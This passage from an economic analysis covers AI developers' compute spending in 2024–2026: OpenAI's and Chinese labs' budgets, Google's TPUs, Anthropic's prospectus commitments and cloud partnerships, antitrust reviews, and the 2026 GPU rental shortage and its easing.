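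MiniMax fits that prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from the Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the research behind those models, but it shows that the three companies' shares are close once one uncertain estimate changes. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

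Learning from the leader appears to explain only a small part of the gap in spending, even if the figures are taken at face value. OpenAI's final runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's and 18 times as much as Z.ai's. The rest of the gap, a factor of 2.4 for MiniMax and 1.3 for Z.ai, comes from OpenAI spending more on experiments for each dollar of final training. A company repeating OpenAI's 2024 final runs at the same cost would need about $2.1 billion if it spent on experiments in the same proportion as MiniMax, or $3.9 billion in the same proportion as Z.ai. This calculation assumes that the cost of experiments rises in proportion to the cost of final runs. It may also understate the benefit of following, since distillation and published methods can make the final run smaller too.

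In August 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that training involves many choices, including a model's size and architecture and how to divide the compute, and that companies will take very different technical routes, as reported in 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). In his account, developing a model is more than copying a known method. A chief executive has reasons to tell investors that his company is original, but Z.ai's low share of spending on final runs is consistent with what he said.

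The three companies also spent their money on different things. OpenAI was building the most capable general models it could for a very large consumer business. MiniMax earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from its video generator, Hailuo, and by August 2026 it was giving its text models about four times the training resources of its video models. A different mix of products would change the share of spending that goes to final training runs, even if a company learned nothing from its rivals. The 23- to 35-fold gap therefore measures the difference between these companies' budgets, and a developer trying to match OpenAI's models could not expect to spend that much less than OpenAI.

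### Spending since 2024

OpenAI's computing bill rose to about $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The roughly even split between R&D and inference puts R&D compute at about $8 billion. The audited accounts suggest that R&D's share was larger. Zitron reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D and $6 billion for "cost of revenue", the direct cost of serving customers, which puts R&D at 64% of the two combined.

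The two sources don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in total, more than Epoch estimates it spent on all its computing, but some of that money may have paid for other services. The accounts may also record the cost of answering free users under a different heading. By either measure, R&D compute grew to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its 2024 level, while spending on inference at least tripled.

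OpenAI plans to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with the growth rate of about threefold a year that Epoch's Josh You gives for OpenAI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has not published how much of the 2026 total will go to R&D. If the share is still between half and 64%, R&D compute will cost $25–32 billion, at least five times the 2024 figure. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 also went to R&D, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

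Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect it to spend around $600 billion on compute over several years, and that the figure had risen to $856 billion by July. The company was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

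MiniMax has also raised its spending, but not enough to catch up. 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that the company's R&D expenses more than doubled to $297 million in the first half of 2026. That total includes salaries, but even if all of it had gone on computing, OpenAI would have spent about 42 times as much over six months, assuming half of its $50 billion goes to R&D.

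MiniMax and Z.ai spent more on R&D compute relative to revenue than OpenAI did. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about 1.4 times its revenue in 2024 and between 0.6 and 0.8 times in 2025, when sales reached $13 billion. MiniMax spent 2.7 times its revenue on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 6.8 times its revenue in the first half of that year. Inference cost MiniMax only $38 million and Z.ai $9 million over the same periods, so most of their compute spending went to development, which they had to pay for regardless of sales. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $117 million in the first half of 2026, but its R&D expenses were still 2.5 times its revenue.

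## Google and Anthropic: owning computing capacity and renting it from rivals

Google designs most of its AI chips itself and divides them among its own models, its other products and its cloud customers. Anthropic rents nearly all the chips it uses, many of them from Google, which also competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

### Why Google designs its own chips

Google calls its chips Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chip company Broadcom helps turn Google's designs into chips that a factory can produce, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A company that buys from Nvidia pays for the manufacturing and for Nvidia's profit. Nvidia has recently kept between 70 and 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of its products.

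Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would sell it for $40,000. If Broadcom keeps half of what Google pays, Google gets a chip of the same speed for $20,000. Google still pays Broadcom's margin, so it avoids only part of Nvidia's, and it has to pay for the design and the software itself. The number of chips that justifies this expense is

break-even chips = design cost ÷ saving per chip

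If a new generation of chips costs $2 billion to design, Google has to use 100,000 of them before the savings cover that. With a million chips, design adds only $2,000 to the cost of each. For a start-up that needed 20,000 chips, design would add $100,000 to the cost of each, far more than the start-up would save.

Google has about five million H100-equivalents, mostly TPUs, which is well past that point. Every TPU that outside customers rent or buy spreads the design cost further. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

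### How Google divides its capacity

Hyperscalers rent out their chips' computing capacity, supply it to their own AI laboratories and use it to improve other products. At Google, these products include advertising, which depends on recommender systems, and AI summaries in search. Epoch AI does not know which of the three uses is the largest.

The assumptions behind its estimate of DeepMind's chip use do imply a rough division.

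| Use of Google's running chips, end of 2025 | Implied H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's research, training and models in Google's own products | 980,000 |
| DeepMind's models sold to cloud customers | 600,000 |
| Everything else in the cloud business, including chips rented to Anthropic | 1,120,000 |
| Everything else inside Google | 740,000 |

Those assumptions are partly guesswork, so any row could be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. But Google probably rents out a stock of chips comparable to the one its own laboratory uses. Anthropic, which used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in total, rented mainly from Amazon and Google, must be one of Google's largest customers.

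Google could give those chips to DeepMind instead, but it would lose the rent, and Anthropic could try to replace the capacity elsewhere. Withholding the chips would be profitable only if enough of Anthropic's customers moved to Google's models to make up for the lost rent.

Google's shares in Anthropic also affect this calculation. Suppose withholding chips would cost Anthropic $10 billion in profit and add $2 billion to Google's profit from its own models. With a 14% stake, Google would lose $1.4 billion through its shares, plus the rent Anthropic pays for the chips. The stake makes Google less likely to cut Anthropic off, but it also gives Google a reason to compete less hard on price, because it shares in Anthropic's profits.

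### What Anthropic pays for computing

Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus for its public share offering. Computing was its largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply relative to its computing costs between 2025 and mid-2026. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had committed to its capacity in advance, so the cost did not rise in step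 with sales.

These figures combine the cost of training and research with the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development. Its R&D compute therefore cost more than $4.5 billion in six months, close to what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, according to an amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Computing cost $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. About half of that, $5.0 billion, paid for capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to this capacity, which cost "significantly more" than comparable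 long-term capacity, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

Anthropic did not publish the price difference. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, the same chips under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the quarter's operating profit would have been about $1.1 billion.

### How much to reserve in advance

A developer has to order capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, it pays short-term prices or loses customers, and if it orders too much, it pays for idle chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). In about nine cases out of ten, Anthropic would need more capacity than it had reserved.

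A standard inventory model shows how cautious that is. Suppose reserved capacity costs c per unit whether or not the company uses it, and the company can always fill a shortfall at a higher price p. Expected cost is lowest when the company reserves enough to meet demand with probability

F = 1 − c/p

If short-term capacity costs 50% more than reserved capacity, the company should reserve up to the 33rd percentile of its demand forecast. The 10th percentile would be right only if short-term capacity cost about 11% more. A shortage gives the company more reason to reserve extra, since it may find no short-term capacity to rent.

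Amodei went lower so that Anthropic could still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic's customers have made few commitments in return. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customer contracts covered about $10.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic's own obligations for the 12 months from October came to about $70 billion.

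A company with more cash can survive a larger mistake, so it can reserve more computing capacity and pay short-term prices less often. This gives Google an advantage over Anthropic, and Anthropic an advantage over almost every smaller developer.

### The contracts, supplier by supplier

The table combines terms reported by Zinner, Forlini and the newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

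| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud contract | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026–mid-2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
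| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion, estimated | deliveries 2028–2031 | depends on delivery, price and deployment |
| Equipment leases for dedicated data centres | $125.2 billion before interest | five-year leases | Anthropic leases the chips, and partners run the sites |

Anthropic has to pay the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums even if it uses less. Apart from the exception for undelivered Microsoft capacity, it can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly over the contracts' terms, come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

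The largest suppliers depend much less on Anthropic. A year of the Google contract equals about 4% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the figures for Microsoft and Amazon are about 2% and 1.5%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic far more. A year of its contract with the neocloud Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue. Its seven-year, $11.6 billion contract with Akamai is worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's annual revenue.

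### Renting from SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Further agreements followed through October. Together they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

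At that rate Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, more than the average annual minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. The contracts are also much easier to leave. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can give 90 days' notice to end them, so the $120.5 billion is a maximum.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will drop this capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic has said it wants to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply. But SpaceX can also end the agreement, and if it gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose the capacity between April and the end of May 2027.

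Some of the replacements may take longer. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or open to termination, often because a supplier still needs financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027. Other long-term capacity is arriving in the meantime, so Anthropic would still have new supply if it lost SpaceX. But a frontier developer that depends on a competitor's chips could lose a large part of its capacity in three months.

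### Anthropic's plan for dedicated data centres

Anthropic's plan to reduce this dependence is called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside them. It secures the sites early and chooses most of the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.

Anthropic commits to power and chips separately, whereas a cloud contract combines the two decisions. Some power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). One site could therefore house four successive generations of chips. Anthropic could change chip suppliers between generations, but would have to keep paying for the site even if it no longer needed it.

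Anthropic will control more of its computing this way without owning much of it. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The partners borrow to build, and lenders accept Anthropic's promise to pay rent as security. A small developer could not offer the same security.

The plan also leaves in place Anthropic's ties to companies that sell it other things. Broadcom, which works on Google's TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and has offered up to $42 billion in financing for the rent.

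### What the published totals include

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. The lowest comes from Reuters reporting on a draft prospectus in September, as summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a rounded total of $800 billion, based on the public filing in October. Other writers added up different parts of the same filing, and Anthropic did not publish a comprehensive total until November.

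| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Dina | commitments in the September draft, most of which Anthropic could not cancel |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion with various suppliers, plus the $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity |
| $630 billion | Tully | seven service contracts and equipment leases, 70% of them by value non-cancellable |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus chip leases |
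| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz | a rounded total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | the same categories in the amendment of November 10 |

The $750 billion figure matches the sum of $475 billion in cloud contracts, $125.2 billion in equipment leases and the upper estimate of $150 billion for later TPUs. It includes the SpaceX contracts at their maximum value, which is one reason not to treat it as a debt. The $800 billion figure is harder to reconstruct. The $475 billion in cloud contracts plus $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun comes to about $796 billion, but the two amounts may overlap.

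Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026. The date looks wrong, or else the amount leaves out some of the largest contracts.

The November totals are the most complete, but they also combine firm and conditional obligations. If Anthropic's conditional and terminable commitments stayed at $213.8 billion, about $687 billion of the latest total is firmer. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The bill for the first 12 months, $70.7 billion, better indicates what a frontier developer has to pay now. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice that amount, before counting any revenue.

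### Suppliers that compete, invest and buy

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "multifaceted and complex". All three need chips for their own AI products and could put those needs ahead of Anthropic's. As suppliers, they can also see how much computing Anthropic wants and learn about its business, which could help them compete with it. They have also invested in Anthropic and are customers for its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that all three resell Claude, so some users get it through them rather than directly from Anthropic.

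Prospectuses list risks that may never occur, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has held back chips or misused information. Anthropic also has some protection because it has spent years building software that distributes its work among Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier raises prices, Anthropic can move some work elsewhere. A smaller developer that has written its training code for one kind of chip has less bargaining power.

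The three cloud companies have little formal control over Anthropic. According to Zinner, agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A supplier without votes can still have influence because it decides when new capacity arrives.

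### Investment that returns as cloud revenue

When a cloud company invests in a developer that rents its chips, some of the money comes back as revenue. Suppose the cloud company pays $5 billion for shares, and the developer spends the full amount on computing that costs $3 billion to provide. The cloud company records $5 billion of sales and keeps the shares, but its cash has fallen by only $3 billion. In general,

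net cash cost = investment × (1 − share spent with the investor × cloud margin)

where the margin is the part of the cloud company's sales left after the cost of providing the computing. An ordinary investment fund would have to pay the full $5 billion for the same shares.

The cloud company gets the discount only if its chips would otherwise sit idle. In a shortage, it could rent them to someone else for $5 billion, so it gives up as much as the fund does. The 2026 shortage therefore weakens the claim that cloud companies can buy stakes in developers at a discount, but they still have the advantage of being able to promise scarce capacity along with the money.

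The 2026 agreements tie financing to computing more directly. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions under certain computing agreements. That further amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its right to buy shares alongside the public offering. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements.

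Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that could not be converted into shares without exceeding its 12% cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can collect by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

Financing from Google and Amazon would cover only part of Anthropic's cloud contracts with them, even if Anthropic drew all of it and spent each company's money on that company's cloud. The $30 billion from Google equals about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending on Google's cloud, and the $20 billion from Amazon equals about 18% of its minimum spending on Amazon's. Customers or other investors have to provide the rest. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, and its third-quarter revenue exceeded Google's $10 billion share purchase.

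The rising value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic matters more to Amazon than the cash it gets back when Anthropic buys its cloud services. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and loans at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. That value depends on Anthropic's share price. If demand for AI fell, Amazon could lose much of it, and Anthropic might have trouble paying for its computing capacity at the same time.

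### Whether these deals keep others out

Critics see a barrier because the cloud companies choose which developers get both money and chips. A developer without such a partner has to raise cash from investors who can't provide computing, then compete for whatever capacity remains. Long contracts also take chips off the market for years. When a supplier lends a customer the money to buy from it, reported demand can look stronger than customers' own revenue would support. That encourages more construction and pushes up the price of chips for everyone else.

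The deals can also reduce competition between cloud providers. A developer that has to spend $110 billion with Amazon can't move that money to a cheaper rival, and a new cloud company may struggle to find large customers that aren't already committed elsewhere.

Anthropic itself is the strongest evidence on the other side. It had no data centres and little revenue when Amazon and Google first invested, and it now competes with Google at the frontier. A ban on such investments might have left Google and OpenAI with one fewer serious rival. Anthropic's contracts with neoclouds also help those companies borrow money and build data centres, which could eventually increase the computing capacity available to others.

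Both arguments can be right, because they concern different companies. Supplier investment helped Anthropic enter the market, but it does little for a developer that no cloud company has backed. A new entrant also faces higher costs than Anthropic did in 2023, and the most obvious partners already own stakes in a competitor or run their own laboratories. No published data show how many developers sought similar deals and failed, so the size of the barrier is a matter of judgement. The reserved capacity is easier to measure and probably matters more, because a contract for $121.3 billion of computing ties up chips whether or not the supplier owns shares in the customer.

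### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' clouds.

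The FTC staff warned that such terms could leave other developers short of computing capacity and engineers, make it harder to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later. The report covers agreements made before Anthropic's 2026 contracts, which are many times larger.

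In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, whose main investors they were, and did not open a full investigation into either. In September it decided that Amazon's partnership fell outside its merger powers, because Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. In November it decided that Google had not gained the lowest level of control over Anthropic that UK merger law covers, known as "material influence".

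Anthropic has almost certainly passed the revenue test's threshold since then. Its sales ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and Parliament has raised the threshold only to £100 million. The CMA would find it harder to decide whether Google has influence over Anthropic, because the usual evidence is votes and board seats, and Google's shares carry no votes. A test based on votes can miss the power of a supplier that controls the delivery of chips.

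US prosecutors came closer to breaking up one of these partnerships in November 2024. After winning their case against Google's search monopoly, they asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would help its larger rivals, including Google. In March 2025 the prosecutors dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. They had partly accepted the argument that a supplier's investment can support competition.

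Authorities then turned to the cloud market. In July 2025 a CMA panel recommended that the agency consider, early in 2026, whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for how they treat customers and rivals. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to regulate the two companies' cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about 12 months. Neither step covered Google, which has a smaller share of ordinary cloud revenue but owns more AI chips than either company.

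## The computing shortage of 2026 and its effect on smaller buyers

Anthropic covered its shortage of computing in 2026 by paying high short-term prices. Smaller developers wanted many of the same chips but had less money to bid for them. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and also arranges some rentals itself. In May, Epoch AI put the year's rise in GPU-hour prices at about 30% and called OpenAI and Anthropic the "most likely culprits".

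Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected the H100 to get cheaper as Nvidia delivered its successor, the Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips include the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300 versions that Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It put the figure at about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when a model works through a long programming task. Epoch roughly estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so capacity could have been ample or already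 short.

The growth rates are clearer evidence of a shortage. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At these rates, if capacity starts at five times demand, demand overtakes it in about 18 months.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand for chips, because a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. Capacity for long tasks also grew faster than Epoch AI had expected, increasing 4.6-fold in the year to November, according to its *Our latest work*. At that rate, demand would take about two years to overtake a fivefold surplus.

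Rising component prices also held back supply. Memory prices were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result.

### How companies rent chips

On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage leaves customers with nothing to rent at the advertised price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. The firm's composite index, which draws heavily on cloud companies' market prices, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third.

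A customer that reserves capacity commits to a number of chips for a fixed period and usually pays whether or not it uses them. Start-ups and smaller laboratories mostly sign for one to three years, while frontier developers sign for four or five years and take 24,000 chips or more at a time. Many contracts also require prepayment, typically 25% of the total.

Neoclouds buy chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rent them to these customers. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, explain how their lenders decide what to finance. A lender looks mainly at the debt service coverage ratio:

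coverage = cash the cluster generates ÷ interest and principal due

Banks want a neocloud to have at least $13 million of cash for every $10 million of loan payments, a ratio of 1.3. A five-year contract with a hyperscaler makes that cash predictable, but a series of one-year contracts with start-ups doesn't, because rents could fall or a customer could fail before the neocloud has repaid the loan.

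This makes small customers expensive to serve. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on part of a loan backed by Meta's commitment, but about 10% on its unsecured bonds. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's financing cost from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. A neocloud that charges the same rent to both therefore earns far more from one hyperscaler than from fifty start-ups.

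### What start-ups had to accept

By July 2026, renting a GB300 cost about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and $4 an hour on a six-year contract. A start-up that needed 1,000 of them would pay $59 million for one year. At the six-year price it would pay $35 million a year, but it would have to commit to $210 million, perhaps long before it knew whether its product would sell.

Long contracts did not always bring a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price to secure chips for later.

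By July, only a few neoclouds still offered one-year contracts, and some of those required up to 100% of the price in advance. For the 1,000 GB300s, full prepayment means paying $59 million upfront instead of about $15 million. A neocloud that collects enough prepayments can build the cluster with its customers' money. Start-ups that couldn't meet these terms rented fewer chips than they needed, settled for a different chip or waited months for delivery.

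Small orders could be as hard to fill as large ones. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had sold out. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting single servers. Frontier developers were also renewing contracts for older chips, which might otherwise have gone to smaller customers. By October, competition for capacity had led rival companies to form alliances and executives to intervene personally, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026).

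Inference resellers were in a particularly difficult position. They rent chips, run models on them, often open-weight ones, and sell the tokens. Their cost is

cost per million tokens = rent per GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens per GPU-hour

Epoch's model estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s produces about 400,000 output tokens a second for 8,000-token requests, or 20 million an hour per chip. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the rent comes to 20 cents per million tokens; at $6.75 an hour, it comes to 34 cents. If the chips are busy only 30% of the time, these costs rise to 67 cents and $1.12. A reseller on a one-year contract can therefore lose money at a price that is still profitable for a competitor with a six-year contract.

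Resellers could not easily pass the higher rent on to customers because token prices fell during the year. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some resellers responded by buying chips, as The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported. Owning chips protects a reseller from refusals and from rent increases at renewal, but demand may fall before the chips pay for themselves, which takes several years. Resellers had generally refused to rent for more than a year because they couldn't predict demand. An owner can at least sell the chips if customers leave, which a company with a long rental contract cannot do.

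### Nvidia's guarantees to neoclouds

Nvidia began to guarantee some neoclouds' income so that they could serve smaller customers. Each guarantee lasts about six years. During that time, Nvidia promises to rent the cluster from the neocloud at prices agreed in advance if no customer will pay more. In return, Nvidia takes part of any rent above the guaranteed price.

In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a customer pays $6.75 an hour and Nvidia's guarantee is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Because the bank can rely on Nvidia's credit instead of a hyperscaler's, it can finance a cluster for customers who want contracts of a year or less.

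Nvidia has its own reason to offer these guarantees, since the hyperscalers are its largest customers and some of them design competing chips. The guarantees give small buyers more providers to rent from, but those providers depend on Nvidia, which already supplies most AI chips.

### Falling rents in November and December

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which relies on a SemiAnalysis note to clients, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google were paying for large ones. It also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below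 the market price on November 23.

The returned chips are weak evidence that Anthropic needed less computing. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so 50,000 of them equal about 4% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and its capacity has grown since. Anthropic had already said it wanted to replace expensive short-term capacity.

There were signs of excess capacity elsewhere. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). On December 4, SemiAnalysis reported that rental contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many of the contracts it tracks (金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026)).

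GPU rents remained well above their level at the end of the summer. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October on an index of completed deals from the data company Ornn, but the B200 had fallen only about 9% from its peak. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that B200 prices had risen 40% in three months according to Ornn and 20% according to SemiAnalysis. Prices for different chips could also move in opposite directions, as in the last week of November, when the B200 rose and the B300 fell (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

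| Date | Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | GB300, one-year contract | $6.75 | Nishball and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GB300, six-year contract | about $4.00 | Nishball and colleagues |
| Early September 2026 | B200, two indexes | $5.52 and $6.38 | Сизов |
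| November 23, 2026 | H200, completed deals | $6.53 | Parekh |
| November 28, 2026 | B300, implied price | $10.85 | EconoTimes |
| Early December 2026 | B200, two indexes | $6.62 and $8.92 | Сизов |

The rows differ in chip, contract length and method, so they don't form a single series. The two B200 indexes differ by about a third even in the same week.

Part of the new supply came from a US rule that stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Estimates of the freed capacity range from 300 megawatts to a gigawatt. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, that could power 144,000 to 480,000 chips. Ornn's head of markets described the resulting dip in on-demand prices as a one-time event. Larger additions were due in 2027, when JPMorgan expected chip makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

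### Concentration and demand as causes

Most of the rise in prices probably came from fast-growing demand and limited production of chips and memory. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers had bought their tokens from fifty smaller developers, those developers would also have needed many chips.

The two companies grew substantially, but not enough to absorb all the new supply. They started with 2.9 million of the 12–16 million H100-equivalents in operation. If their capacity quadrupled in 2026 while the world's tripled, they would take 8.7 million of the 24–32 million added, or 27–36%. Most of the new capacity would still go to others, including the hyperscalers' own services.

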